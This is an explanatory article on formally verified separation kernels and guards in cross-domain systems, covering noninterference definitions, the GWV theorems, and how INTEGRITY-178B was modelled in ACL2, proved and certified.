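# Formally verified separation kernels and guards in cross-domain systems

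## Cross-domain systems, separation kernels and machine-checked proofs

A cross-domain system is equipment that lets chosen data pass between computer networks of different sensitivity and blocks the rest. The main users are armed forces and intelligence agencies, which keep secret and unclassified information on separate networks but still need to move some of it between them. For a few of these systems, engineers have proved mathematically that the underlying software or hardware keeps its parts separate, and a computer program has checked every step of the proof. Such products are called "formally verified", but the proof may cover either a simplified model of the product or the code that actually runs, which are very different achievements.

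### A guard and the computer beneath it

A navy might keep the movements of its ships on a secret network, while a harbour authority on an unclassified network needs a short arrival report every hour. A guard between the two networks inspects each message and determines whether it may pass. It might require a fixed format, delete a field, round a position to the nearest ten miles or search for forbidden words. *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong et al., 2008) gives field removal, loss of precision and keyword checks as typical filtering functions. A human can also do the filtering. In the ACCAT Guard, an early American system, messages travelled freely from the less classified side to the more classified one, but a "Security Watch Officer" viewed each message going the other way on a screen and decided whether to release it.

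After the guard, the arrival report crosses a data diode, a link that physically carries data in one direction only, so nobody on the harbour's network can use that line to attack the guard. *vCDS*, a design by Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues for a cross-domain system that can run in the cloud, describes a diode pointing the other way, from the less classified network to the more classified one. A diode pointing that way keeps the secrets in by itself. The diode in the harbour case points outwards and doesn't limit what leaves, so secrecy depends entirely on the guard.

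The guard is a program that runs on a computer alongside an operating system, network drivers and much other software. The driver that receives packets from the secret network and the driver that feeds the outgoing link are on the same machine. Even if the guard's rules are perfect, a bug or planted code could let the first driver copy a packet into the second one's memory, and the packet would leave without passing through the guard. All of this software therefore belongs to the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. Boettcher and colleagues work through a similar case, an encryption device on an ordinary operating system. Its policy is simply that unencrypted data must never reach the outer network, but to show that the device obeys it, an engineer would need evidence that the operating system, the network protocols and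 the applications are all fully correct.

The Anderson Panel, whose 1972 report shaped most later work on computer security, set three requirements for any mechanism that checks access. It must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Later designers use the acronym NEAT, for non-bypassable, evaluatable, always invoked and tamper-proof. *Multiple independent levels of safety and security* (2005) presents these four properties as practical to prove mathematically once the critical code is small. In their survey *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (2017), however, Zhao, Sanán and colleagues find them hard to formalise and hard to prove directly. Engineers usually prove only that the platform keeps programs apart and lets information move only along authorised channels. If every authorised channel out of the secret side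 runs through the guard, then no information can leave that side without passing through it.

### Rushby's separation kernel

Designers in the 1970s built security kernels, small operating-system cores that imposed a single policy on the whole machine, typically that information may flow from less classified to more classified programs and never back. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, argued that this approach was failing and that better engineering would not fix it. His example is a program that queues files for a printer. It has to read files of every classification, so it runs at the highest level. But the policy then forbids it to delete a low-level user's file after printing, because deletion counts as a downward flow of information. Designers therefore exempted the program from the policy and called it a "trusted process".

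The mismatch was worse for guards. A guard's purpose is to send information downwards, which the kernel under the ACCAT Guard forbade. The guard's builders had to put the downward transfers into trusted processes designed to bypass the kernel's central rule, and verifying those processes took far more resources than they had planned. Rushby also objected that nobody had a definition of security that covered the kernel and these processes together, so nobody could say what needed to be proved.

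Rushby proposed to start from separate boxes. In a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a public network, for example, one box, "red", handles the unencrypted side and another, "black", handles the network side. An encryption unit connects them. The network needs unencrypted packet headers to route the packets, so a second wire carries the headers from red to black. A small program on that wire, the censor, checks that whatever passes looks like a legitimate header. The software in red is too large to verify, but it does not need verification because red has only two wires to black and both restrict what it can send. The encryption unit is trusted hardware, and the censor is the only critical program left. Rushby acknowledged that red can still hide a little information in the choice of valid headers, but he wrote that a fairly simple censor can reduce the rate of such leakage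 to an acceptable level.

Four separate computers cost more than one, so most designers would want to put everything on a single processor. Rushby introduced the separation kernel for this purpose. It is a small operating-system core that divides one computer into partitions, each with its own programs and memory, and allows only the flows between them that its configuration lists. The kernel succeeds if the shared machine is indistinguishable, to the programs in every partition, from a set of separate machines joined by known wires. It does not use labels such as "secret" or "unclassified", and no program needs an exemption from its rules. One team can therefore prove that the kernel separates the partitions without knowing what will run on it, while another independently verifies the guard as if it had a computer to itself.

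The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment at Malvern had already built a working kernel, the Secure User Environment, on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It occupied about 5,000 words of memory. The builders kept it small by limiting what it did. Each partition held a fixed block of memory permanently, and the kernel did no scheduling, so a partition ran until it chose to hand over the processor. The builders also banned direct memory access, the usual fast route between devices and memory, because it bypasses the hardware that keeps partitions apart.

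Useful systems need some connections between partitions, so the prover must show that there are no others, which is harder than proving complete isolation. Rushby's solution was to remove the known channels on paper and prove that the partitions were then isolated. In software, a channel from partition A to partition B is a shared object X that A writes and B reads. Rushby replaced X with X1 wherever A uses it and with X2 wherever B does. If A and B are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them. He admitted that the argument is indirect, because it proves something about an altered system and draws a conclusion about the real one, and that some readers might find it specious. He defended it by arguing that the alteration only renames things, so its consequences are fully understood. He then expressed isolation as six conditions on the machine's states, inputs and outputs,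 an early attempt at the exact separation theorems that later kernels needed.

### MILS

Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, extended the idea to a three-layer structure with separation at the bottom. Suitable hardware came later. By the late 1990s aircraft makers were using kernels that let several flight functions share one computer safely, and processors could switch between partitions tens or hundreds of thousands of times a second. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the National Security Agency backed an architecture based on this approach, called Multiple Independent Levels of Security (MILS). Aviation Today's *MILS Operating Systems Safety and Security* (2006) reported that MILS was a requirement on the F-22 and F-35 fighters, but that the merits of the concept were still undecided.

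In the version that Boettcher, Rushby and colleagues describe, a designer works in two steps. The first is to draw a diagram of boxes and arrows, in which an arrow is a permitted one-way flow and a missing arrow means no flow. Extra boxes carry no penalty at this stage, so the designer uses as many as will keep the critical ones simple. The harbour system needs three: software for the secret network, the guard, and software for the outgoing link. One arrow runs from the secret network's software to the guard, and another from the guard to the outgoing link's software. Only the guard needs verification against a security policy. The software on either side can be large, buggy or even hostile, because the secret network's software has no direct path to the outgoing link, and the outgoing link's software receives only what the guard has passed.

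The second step maps the drawing onto equipment. Some boxes may become separate machines, with data diodes for the arrows between them, and others may become partitions under a separation kernel. A finished system then needs four pieces of evidence:

1. each critical program obeys its own local policy;
2. those local policies, together with the arrows, add up to the policy of the whole system;
3. the kernel really separates its partitions;
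4. the kernel's configuration matches the drawing.

Boettcher and colleagues hoped that vendors would supply the first and third with their components, leaving the second and fourth to whoever assembles the system. They called this a bold idea and noted that aircraft regulators did not certify partitioned avionics that way.

The kernel reads the permitted flows from a configuration file when it starts. Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote the US government's requirements for separation kernels, state in *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* that people outside the product are responsible for ensuring that this file is correct and uncorrupted. One wrong line in it can open a direct route from the secret side to the exit, and even a fully verified kernel will then carry the traffic.

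Zhao and colleagues compared twenty separation kernels from industry and universities and found that every one with a published size had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which is small enough for formal verification. Yet according to *MILS Architecture*, a report from the European project EURO-MILS, vendors had claimed MILS compliance for their products since the mid-2000s, although no standard or formal definition of it existed. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a claim of compliance which property, if any, someone has proved.

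### What a proof establishes

Suppose the last stage of the harbour guard is a program of two lines, meant to keep reports short:

```
if length > 200 then length := 200
send the first length bytes of the report
```

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must do. For this program, it could be that at most 200 bytes leave, whatever the report and its stated length. A formal specification expresses such a statement in mathematical notation, with rules for deriving consequences from it.

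A tester would run the program with lengths of 0, 199, 200, 201 and perhaps a million, and count the bytes. A 32-bit length has about 4.3 billion possible values, and at a millionth of a second per run the tester could try them all in 72 minutes. With a second 32-bit input, trying every combination would take more than half a million years. Real guards read messages thousands of bits long, so in practice testers can try only a sample of the possible inputs.

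A proof covers all the values at once. If the length exceeds 200, the first line sets it to 200 and the second sends 200 bytes. If it does not, the first line changes nothing and the second sends at most 200 bytes. These are the only two cases, so the specification holds for every input, including those no tester would think of.

The proof holds only under assumptions, which are statements it uses without proving them. The argument above treats the length as an ordinary whole number. On many machines, the first line could read the length as a signed number, which can be negative, while the sending routine reads the same 32 bits as unsigned. A length of −1 would pass the check because it is smaller than 200, but the sending routine would read it as 4,294,967,295 and send whatever it found in memory. The machine would then break the rule even though every step of the proof was valid, because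 the two lines read the same bits differently. Stepney, in *Formal Design Methods*, recommends formally specifying a system's environment as well as the system itself, because this exposes such assumptions.

The specification can also be too weak. Its two lines allow the program to send a password, which fits easily into 200 bytes. They also don't restrict when the report leaves, so a hostile program on the secret side could signal to an accomplice by sending it early or late.

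The proof for a kernel of several thousand lines is far too long for a reviewer to check reliably by eye, so engineers use machine-checked proofs, in which a program has verified every step. *Formal Proof* (Kassios, 2009) describes a formal proof as a calculation that follows precise rules, which is why a program can check it. People still write the specification, choose the assumptions and usually guide the proof. According to lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, Isabelle, the checker used for the seL4 kernel's proofs, produces every theorem through one small logical core, so an error elsewhere in the tool is less likely to let a false theorem through. ACL2, the checker used for the commercial kernel INTEGRITY-178B, has no such core. This difference matters, but probably much less than the risk that a correct proof rests on a false assumption.

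A formally proven system can still fail if one of its assumptions is false, and an attacker who has read the proof knows which assumptions to target. Daughety and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that trust can be broken but formally proven trustworthiness cannot. They are more convincing when they object that vendors of cross-domain systems do not release their specifications and evaluation results, so outsiders cannot check what anyone has established.

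### Certification, and two questions

Governments mostly judge these products by certification. A laboratory examines the product under an international standard, the Common Criteria (2022), which grades the rigour of the examination in seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. The evidence can be informal (ordinary prose), semiformal (a notation with fixed syntax and defined meaning, such as a state diagram) or formal (a notation whose meaning rests on mathematics, which makes proofs possible). Prose is enough up to EAL4. EAL5 requires semiformal descriptions of the product's functions and design, EAL6 adds a formal model of selected security policies, and EAL7 adds a formal specification and a formal presentation of the high-level design. Even EAL7 requires only a complete mapping from the source code to the design and thorough testing, not a proof about the code itself. In *Mind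 the Gap*, Beckert, Bruns and Grebing warn that people commonly mistake these levels for a measure of security, when they measure the quality of the assurance behind the vendor's claims. According to the introductory part of the Common Criteria (2022), which also addresses buyers, an evaluation has meaning only for the properties and methods that it covered.

A product can therefore be certified at a high level with little proof, and one with an extensive proof may not be certified at all. What does a machine-checked proof add to a certification, and is it worth the cost?

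The other question, which comes from outside the military, is whether the methods that produced proved kernels and guards could help protect the weights of AI models, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. AI companies keep these weights in data centres that must still send answers to customers all day. One proposal is to put every system with direct access to the weights into an isolated enclave and cap how much data can leave over its only outbound link. A device enforcing that cap would have one advantage over the harbour guard, because it would only need to count data, whereas the harbour guard's designers must define which reports are harmless. Whether the counting can be made as hard to bypass as a good guard depends on the underlying platform.

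## What it means to prove that partitions are separate

Proving that a kernel separates its partitions requires an exact definition of separation, and several early attempts to define it failed. Even the channel-cutting argument of 1981 had a subtle flaw, as Rushby conceded in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992), although the part that proves complete isolation survived with minor corrections. The definitions that replaced it compare two runs of the same machine that differ only in secret information. If an outsider can tell the runs apart, information has leaked.

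A machine with three memory cells is enough to show how these definitions work. Cell h (for "high") holds a number from the secret network, g belongs to the guard, and l (for "low") holds what the outgoing link transmits. In each step the machine does two things at once:

```
g := h mod 16
l := old g
```

Here "h mod 16" is the remainder when h is divided by 16, and h keeps its value unless the software on the secret side changes it. Two runs that start with the same g and l but a different h develop like this:

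| | h, g, l if h = 200 | h, g, l if h = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 200, 5, 0 | 7, 5, 0 |
| After one step | 200, 8, 5 | 7, 7, 5 |
| After two steps | 200, 8, 8 | 7, 7, 7 |

After one step, l is 5 in both runs. After two steps, it is 8 in one and 7 in the other, so somebody on the harbour's network can tell the runs apart. The designers intended this, because a guard exists to release some information. A useful definition of separation has to accept this machine and reject one in which h reaches l by any other route.

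### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer proposed noninterference in 1982. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with its commands affects what the second group can see. In Rushby's version, the machine starts in a state s0, takes actions one at a time and returns an output for each. Every action a belongs to one partition, dom(a), and a policy lists which partitions may influence which. For a sequence of actions α and a partition v, purge(α, v) is the sequence that remains after deleting every action by a partition that may not influence v. The machine is secure if, for every α and every a,

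```
output(run(s0, α), a) = output(run(s0, purge(α, dom(a))), a)
```

where run(s0, α) is the state the machine reaches after α. In words, a partition that probes the machine with an action a gets the same answer as if the forbidden partitions had never acted.

To apply this to the example, we can split each step into two actions without changing its effect. The link's software copies g into l, and then the guard refills g from h. The policy permits only flows from the secret software to the guard and from the guard to the link. Suppose h is 7, the secret software writes 200 into it, and two full steps follow. The link's software then reads 8. The secret software may not influence the link directly, so purge deletes its write, h stays at 7, and the link's software reads 7. Because the two readings differ, the machine fails the test even though it works as intended.

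The definition forbids all influence, even through an intermediary. Permitting a direct flow from the secret software to the link would make the test pass, but it would also permit unrestricted communication between them. Rushby concluded that the original definition makes sense only for transitive policies, in which A may influence C whenever A may influence B and B may influence C. He also proved that these are exactly the multilevel policies of the "unclassified, secret, top secret" kind. A guard needs an intransitive policy, in which high data may reach low only through the guard.

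### Letting the guard through

Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt at intransitive policies was incorrect, and Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory treatment. Haigh and Young delete fewer actions. They keep a secret action in the sequence only if a later chain of permitted influence could have carried it to the observer. In the example, if the guard acts after the write of 200, the write stays, so nothing is deleted and the two sides of the equation are identical. If the link's software copies g and reads l before the guard has acted, the write is deleted, and l must be the same with and without it. It is 5 either way, so the machine passes.

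Now suppose the kernel has a bug, or somebody has planted one, and the link's copying action becomes

```
l := g + (h mod 2)
```

Here g is again 5, and the link's software reads l before the guard acts. If the secret software has written 200, which is even, l is 5. If it has not, h is still 7 and l is 6. The last bit of h has reached the link without passing through the guard, which violates the definition.

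Sequences can be arbitrarily long, so Rushby reduced the problem to conditions on single actions. Each partition has a view, which is the set of cells it can observe: h for the secret software, h and g for the guard, g and l for the link. The machine is secure if three conditions hold:

1. the output of an action depends only on the view of the partition that performs it;
2. an action by a partition that may not influence v leaves v's view unchanged;
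3. if two states look alike to v and also to the partition that acts, they still look alike to v after the action.

The second half of condition 3 exempts the guard. When the guard refills g, the link's view changes in a way that depends on h. The condition permits this because it only compares states that already agree on everything the guard can see, including h. The faulty copying action is not exempt because the link performs it. For that action, the condition compares states that agree on g and l but may differ on h, so the new value of l can differ between them.

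Rushby checked by machine that these conditions imply security, a sensible precaution given his argument that Haigh and Young's corresponding theorem was wrong. The definition of security has since turned out to be slightly too permissive. In a system with two secret programs and two guards, for example, it can allow a receiver to learn which secret program acted first even though neither guard had that information. Later theorists proposed stricter definitions. Rushby's three conditions imply at least one of them, so this objection does not affect proofs that rest on those conditions.

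### The GWV theorem

Greve, Wilding and Vanfleet (2003), in *A Separation Kernel Formal Security Policy*, wanted a statement that engineers could prove about an actual kernel and that the builders of a guard could then use. Their theorem, known as GWV after their initials, concerns one step of the machine and the contents of its memory segments. The function segs lists the segments that belong to a partition, current gives the partition that is running, and dia ("direct interaction allowed") lists the segments that may affect a given segment x. For any two states s and t:

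```
if   current(s) = current(t)
and  s and t agree on x
and  s and t agree on every segment that is
     both in dia(x) and in segs(current(s))
then next(s) and next(t) agree on x
```

In the example, a fixed timetable could let the link's software and the guard take turns. The link's partition has the segments g and l, and dia(l) also contains g and l. When the link's software runs, the new value of l may therefore depend only on the previous values of g and l. The correct kernel meets this condition, unlike the faulty one.

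The theorem assumes that the same partition is running in both states, but it does not establish that the same partition will run next. A schedule fixed in advance ensures that it will. If the scheduler reacted to what programs do, the secret software could influence which partition ran next. After a few steps the two runs might have different partitions running, and the theorem would no longer apply. For this reason, Richards (2010), in *Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel*, limits the original GWV to strictly static schedulers, such as the one built into the AAMP7G processor.

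In *An Analysis of the GWV Security Policy*, Alves-Foss and Taylor (2004) showed that GWV implies a form of intransitive noninterference. They first had to adjust the classical conditions, because GWV lets a segment change by itself, as a clock counter does. They also found a gap that a careless user could overlook. The function dia lists where information may come from, but it does not restrict which program moves it. Suppose an audit program may read h to keep a log. Since dia(g) contains h, the theorem allows the audit program to copy all of h into g, and the link's software would then pass it on. Modeling each program's code and saved registers as memory segments closes the gap, because the audit program's code would then be a source for g that dia(g) does not list. Alves-Foss and Taylor also suggested adding the identity of the acting partition to dia.

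### GWVr2 and the dependency graph

The commercial kernel INTEGRITY-178B has a more dynamic scheduler, so its analysts needed a more general theorem. They called it GWVr2, and Richards gives it in one line:

```
(equal (system state) (system* graph state))
```

The function system computes the next state from the current one. The graph lists, for each cell, the cells on which its next value may depend. For the correct kernel it has three entries:

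- h depends on h;
- g depends on h;
- l depends on g.

The function system* computes the next state by running a separate copy of the whole system for each cell, keeping only that cell's new value from each copy, and assembling the results. Each copy receives the true values of only those cells that the graph lists for it. For the other cells, it receives values that would change its result, if any such values exist. If system* produces the same state as system, then no cell's new value depends on cells the graph doesn't list for it. David Greve gives the details in a chapter of *Design and Verification of Microprocessor Systems for High-Assurance Applications*, edited by Hardin (2010).

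For the correct kernel, the copy that computes l receives the true g and a hostile h. It returns 5 whatever h is, and so does the real system. For the faulty kernel with h = 200, the real system sets l to 5, but the copy receives an odd number for h and returns 6, so the equation fails.

According to Greve, engineers had never used GWVr2 in this form, because two simpler statements are together equivalent to it and easier to prove automatically. The first is that if two states agree on the listed sources of a cell that the step computes, the cell must get the same new value in both. The second is that a cell the graph marks as untouched must keep its value. The second statement matters in real kernels, which are full of instructions such as "if this pointer is valid, write to the place it points to". An earlier version, GWVr1, lacked that statement, so every cell the pointer might refer to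 had to list the pointer as a source, and soon every cell depended on every other. GWVr2 lets the graph vary with the state, so only the cell actually written has to list the pointer.

A prover that tries to establish the theorem for the faulty kernel, with the graph above, gets stuck at this point:

```
known:     g1 = g2
to prove:  g1 + (h1 mod 2) = g2 + (h2 mod 2)
```

The subscripts refer to the two states. Nothing connects h1 with h2, because the graph does not list h as a source of l. In a similar experiment in his chapter, Greve deliberately left a source out of the graph of a small program, and the proof checker PVS stopped at an equation of the same kind. A failed proof thus indicates quite precisely which dependency is missing.

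An engineer can make the proof succeed either by repairing the kernel or by adding h to the sources of l and leaving the kernel as it is. Adding h also produces a valid proof of GWVr2, because the theorem only requires the graph to list every dependency. A graph in which every cell depends on every cell satisfies the theorem for any system, since each copy then receives the complete true state and system* computes exactly what system does. Richards contrasts this trivial graph with the minimal one, from which no entry can be removed without making the theorem false. The theorem can also be proved for any other graph that contains the minimal one.

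A proof that GWVr2 holds is therefore no evidence of security until somebody has compared the graph with the policy. The comparison must follow chains of entries as well as single ones. Greve proved that graphs combine, so if l depends on g and g depends on h, then l depends on h over two steps, which matches the 8 and 7 in the table. A reviewer of the harbour system needs to check whether every path from h to l runs through g. Removing g leaves no such path in the correct kernel's graph, but an accurate graph of the faulty kernel still has the direct entry from h to l. No path leads from l or g back to h, so by another of Greve's theorems the link's software cannot affect h however long the machine runs, which is noninterference in the original sense.

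A real kernel has far more than three cells, so analysts group them, for instance by partition, before comparing the graph with the policy. Grouping is safe if it never loses a dependency, even if it adds some. A coarse graph may therefore show flows that do not exist, and the reviewer must refine the graph or explain those flows.

### From the specification to the code

Engineers usually prove a property about a short specification and then carry it over to the code by refinement, a proof that the specification allows every behaviour of the program. Andronick, Klein and Murray estimated in *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* (2012) that, for the seL4 kernel, this takes about a tenth of the effort of reasoning about the code directly. The method works without difficulty for functional correctness. If a variable stays below 16 in every run that the specification allows,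 it stays below 16 in every run of the code, because the specification allows all of the code's runs.

Confidentiality is harder because it concerns pairs of runs. Suppose the specification states that when the guard has nothing new to release, l may take any value from 0 to 15. Authors of specifications often leave such choices open so that programmers can do whatever is convenient. The range of permitted values is the same for every h, so on paper l reveals nothing. A programmer then writes

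```
l := h mod 16
```

The specification allows any result between 0 and 15, and the programmer used the secret h to choose one. Every result is in that range, so the refinement proof succeeds, even though the code now sends four bits of h to the link.

Andronick and colleagues dealt with this by strengthening the definition. If two states agree on everything that may legitimately influence a partition, every possible outcome from one must look the same to that partition as every possible outcome from the other. The open choice of l fails this test because a single starting state could lead to 3 or 9. A specification that passes can leave a choice open only if no partition can see the result. Code that refines the specification can produce only outcomes it permits, and these still look alike to the partition, so refinement preserves confidentiality. The stronger definition means more work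 for whoever writes the specification. A few parts of seL4's specification were too abstract for the confidentiality proof, and the team had to write more concrete versions.

Real kernels also differ from the definitions in other ways. In Rushby's model each action belongs to a fixed partition, but a real kernel that receives a request has to look up which program is running. Andronick and colleagues therefore let the owner of an action depend on the state, and treated the scheduler as a partition that may influence all the others but may not be influenced by them. In *Formal Specification of a Generic Separation Kernel*, Verbeek and Schmaltz found that they could not directly apply the established theories to PikeOS, a commercial separation kernel, because the models were too abstract. When a PikeOS program sends a message, the kernel first checks the policy, then may wait for the receiver,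 and only then transmits. An interrupt can arrive after each stage, and the kernel can abandon the request partway through. Verbeek and Schmaltz built a more detailed model that includes this behavior and proved intransitive noninterference for it.

### What the theorems leave open

None of these theorems limits what the guard releases. In the example, the kernel has no faults, but the guard still releases four bits of each new value of h. If the guard's line were g := h, the graph would not change, the proof would still succeed, and the link would transmit all of h. Rushby mentions in a footnote that specifying what the intermediate components must do is a separate problem.

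Greve and colleagues illustrated the division of labour with a firewall. They called a memory segment "black" if it contains no sensitive information, and proved that if all of a protected partition's segments start black, they stay black. The proof uses the GWV theorem to show that only the firewall can write to the partition's inbox. It also assumes, as an axiom, that the firewall never puts sensitive data there. For an actual firewall, someone must still decide which data count as sensitive and then prove that the axiom holds.

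The theorems also cover only what the model contains. Suppose the kernel does not clear a processor register when it switches from the secret software to the link's software. If the model contains only h, g and l, the proof succeeds even though the register leaks secret data. Greve warns that any part of the state missing from the chosen cells could serve as a covert channel, a way to signal through something not meant for communication. Models also commonly omit direct memory access. seL4's information-flow theorem, described in *seL4*, holds only if devices cannot use such access.

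A model can leave out moments as well as cells. Alves-Foss and Taylor point out that GWV compares memory only after the kernel has stopped one partition and before it starts the next. A program could put a secret into the memory of a network card and overwrite it with harmless data before the next comparison. The card might have sent the secret by then, but the theorem would still hold. The three-cell model also has no clock. If the guard took longer to process even values of h than odd ones, the delay could reveal the last bit of h to the link, even though every entry in the table stayed the same.

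## How INTEGRITY-178B was proved and certified, and why its profile was withdrawn

Rockwell Collins, an American maker of aircraft electronics, proved separation for a processor, the AAMP7G, before it turned to an operating system. The AAMP7G's separation kernel is part of its microcode, the built-in routines that carry out each machine instruction. The microcode switches between partitions and keeps each one within its own memory. The company's engineers modelled the microcode in the language of the proof checker ACL2 and proved the original GWV theorem for the model. In 2005 the National Security Agency (NSA) approved the processor to handle unclassified and top secret data at the same time.

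INTEGRITY-178B was harder to verify because it was a kernel written in C, with many pointers and a dynamic scheduler. Green Hills Software had written it for aircraft, where a fault in one application must never disturb another or make it miss a deadline. It already ran in systems that met Level A of DO-178B, the strictest level of the aviation software standard. Richards, a Rockwell Collins engineer, cites a 2002 comparison by Alves-Foss, Rinker and Taylor, who concluded that a product from a Level A system could reach EAL7 with a few additions, chiefly formal analysis. Green Hills and Rockwell Collins worked together on that analysis.

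### What the SKPP demanded

Before it could certify a separation kernel at this level, the US government wanted a protection profile, a list of security requirements for a whole class of products. The NSA called the first planning meetings in 2003 and published the Separation Kernel Protection Profile (SKPP) in June 2007. Levin and colleagues, who wrote it, say it took four years because so much of the work was new. No earlier US government profile for a product had aimed at "high robustness". In *High Robustness Requirements in a Common Criteria Protection Profile*, Nguyen, Levin and Irvine describe this as a grade for products that protect valuable data against extremely sophisticated and well-funded attackers.

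A conforming kernel must block every flow between partitions that its configuration does not allow, and must clear memory before another program can use it. It must start in a known secure state, test itself and its hardware, and stop safely if a test fails. The vendor must protect each delivery cryptographically so that the buyer can detect tampering. The official report on the profile, NIAP's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007), adds that the evaluation must include the hardware. (NIAP, the National Information Assurance Partnership, is the NSA-run programme that issues American Common Criteria certificates.)

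The developer must formally state the security policy, formally specify the kernel's interfaces, and show how each more detailed description of the design corresponds to the one above it. Tests must go down to the level of the source code. The developer must also search for covert channels and plan how to keep the evidence current after certification. Finally, NSA testers attack the product, playing an adversary of "high attack potential". The journalist McHale reported that the agency had complete access to the source code for INTEGRITY-178B.

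One set of flow rules determines which partitions may exchange data, and a finer set determines which program may read or write which resource. The original draft of the SKPP required both sets to permit a flow. The harbour system's partition rules would then block any flow from the secret partition to the outgoing link's partition, even if the finer rules allowed it by mistake. Some vendors wanted to use only one set, and the final version permits this. If only the finer rules are active, one mistaken "allow" entry for a program on the secret side overrides the ban between the partitions. Levin and colleagues suggest that vendors keep the stricter original policy as the default. A configuration error can therefore do more damage in one SKPP-conformant kernel than in another.

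### From C code to an ACL2 model

Under the Common Criteria, a developer cannot present the source code as its own low-level design. The INTEGRITY-178B team therefore wrote a model of the kernel in ACL2's language and kept it as close to the C code as possible. Every action in either one has a counterpart in the other. The team also wrote macros that make the ACL2 text look like C, so that a reviewer can compare the two almost line by line.

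In some places the ACL2 model could not closely match the kernel's code. ACL2 has no loops, so the team rewrote each loop as a recursive function. ACL2 also accepts a function only after a proof that it always finishes. Some kernel functions call themselves on the result of another call to themselves, and the usual proof for these is circular because it has to assume that the function finishes. A simple counter limits the depth of these calls, so the team wrote the nested calls out one after another.

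The model represents the kernel's memory as nested structures, like folders on a disk. A path such as `guard/inbox/first` leads to a single value. A C pointer becomes a stored path, and following the pointer means looking up whatever is at that path. Because the model contains no numerical addresses, the same proof can apply to several processors.

The translation also creates gaps between the model and the code. In C, an index beyond the end of an array reaches whatever lies next in memory, perhaps another partition's data, but the path notation treats it as another name inside the same array. Similarly, Richards's translation table turns C's addition into ACL2's, which works on whole numbers of any size, while a C integer overflows at a fixed limit. The ACL2 proof is sound for the real kernel only if such cases cannot occur, and the reviewers who compare the model with the code are largely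 responsible for establishing that.

Because a kernel runs indefinitely, the team also had to define the single step that the theorem covers. They chose one pass through the scheduling loop, in which the kernel picks a thread (a single running task) of the current partition, lets it run and saves its state. Each step starts and ends at a point where the previous thread's state is safely stored and the kernel's data identify what runs next. The proof assumes that the system starts in a secure state, an assumption the team justified with separate evidence.

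Nobody knows in advance what the programs inside the partitions will do, so the team modelled them with oracles, functions whose results the model leaves open. One oracle determines how many system calls (requests to the kernel) a program makes during a step, and another determines the type of each call. A theorem that is true for all possible oracle results covers every sequence of calls, including any that a hostile program might choose. The team modelled interrupts, which are signals from devices that need service, the same way.

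This is an elegant way to cover unknown software, but it covers only that software's calls to the kernel. When a program reads or writes memory directly, the kernel isn't involved, so the processor's memory-management hardware has to keep the program within its partition. The model also handles all of a step's interrupts together, before the step ends. That is accurate only if an interrupt cannot disturb a system call partway through, and Verbeek and Schmaltz found that one could in PikeOS.

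### Two lemmas and a linked list

For every function in the model, the team wrote a graph function, which takes the same inputs and returns the cells that the function may change, together with the sources of each. Richards demonstrates the method on a routine that removes an element from a circular list. Each element points to the next and the previous one, and a separate cell marks the first. In simplified notation, the routine is:

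```
remove(list, e):
    n := e.next
    if n is empty: stop
    if n = e:                      (e is the only element)
        list.first := empty
    otherwise:
        if list.first = e: list.first := n
        p := e.prev
        p.next := n
        n.prev := p
    e.next := empty
    e.prev := empty
```

Suppose the list holds messages A, B and C, and the kernel removes B. A's forward link now points to C, C's backward link points to A, and both of B's links are empty.

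To build the graph, a helper function called a crawler walks round the list and collects its elements. For three messages this gives seven cells: three forward links, three backward links and the marker for the first element. The graph lists all seven as cells that may change, each with all seven cells and the routine's two arguments as its sources. Some of these entries are unnecessary, since C's forward link, for instance, keeps its value when B leaves, but they don't invalidate the proof.

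The routine works only if e belongs to the list. If e came from another list, the code would rewrite the links in that list, whose cells are not in the graph. The team therefore attached a hypothesis to each function. For this routine, the hypothesis is that e is a member of the list, and the proof for any function that calls the routine must establish it.

Two lemmas then connect the routine with its graph. They are the two statements that Greve had shown to be equivalent to GWVr2, applied to a single function.

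The Workhorse Lemma concerns the cells that the graph lists as changeable. If two states satisfy the hypothesis and agree on all the sources of such a cell, the cell must have the same value in both after the removal. If the routine made A's forward link skip B only when the secret number h was odd, two states could agree on all seven cells and still end up with different links, because h could be odd in one and even in the other. The lemma would then be false, and the proof would fail.

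The ClearP Lemma covers the cells that the graph does not list as changeable. It requires the states before and after the removal to be identical once all the listed cells are blanked out. If the planted code instead copied h straight into l, the cell that the outgoing link transmits, ClearP would fail because l would have changed without being on the graph's list. The Workhorse Lemma would still hold, because it covers only the listed cells.

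Once both lemmas hold for a function, GWVr2 follows easily for that function. The team then worked upwards from called functions to their callers, ending with a graph for a complete pass through the scheduling loop. Each function's graph must include all the dependencies of any function it calls. Richards does not describe how anyone compared the final graph with the flows that a configuration permits, which is a necessary step.

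### What people checked by hand

Richards calls evidence formal if it includes machine-checked proofs, and semiformal if it is mathematical but some of its proofs are not machine-checked. The evidence for the certificate was a mixture:

| Evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Security policy model (GWVr2) | Formal |
| Specification of the kernel's interfaces | Formal |
| Match between policy model and interface specification | Formal |
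| High-level and low-level designs | Semiformal |
| Match between interface specification and designs | Semiformal |
| Match between low-level design and C code | Comparison by people |
| Hardware-dependent code | Review by hand |
| Secure state after start-up | Separate evidence, outside the ACL2 proof |
| Covert channels | Search by the vendor, with estimates of capacity |

The comparison between the design and the C code is the most important step that no machine checked. If a reviewer overlooked a difference, the theorem would not describe the kernel that runs. The two texts resemble each other closely, which makes such an oversight less likely, but it is hard to judge how much less.

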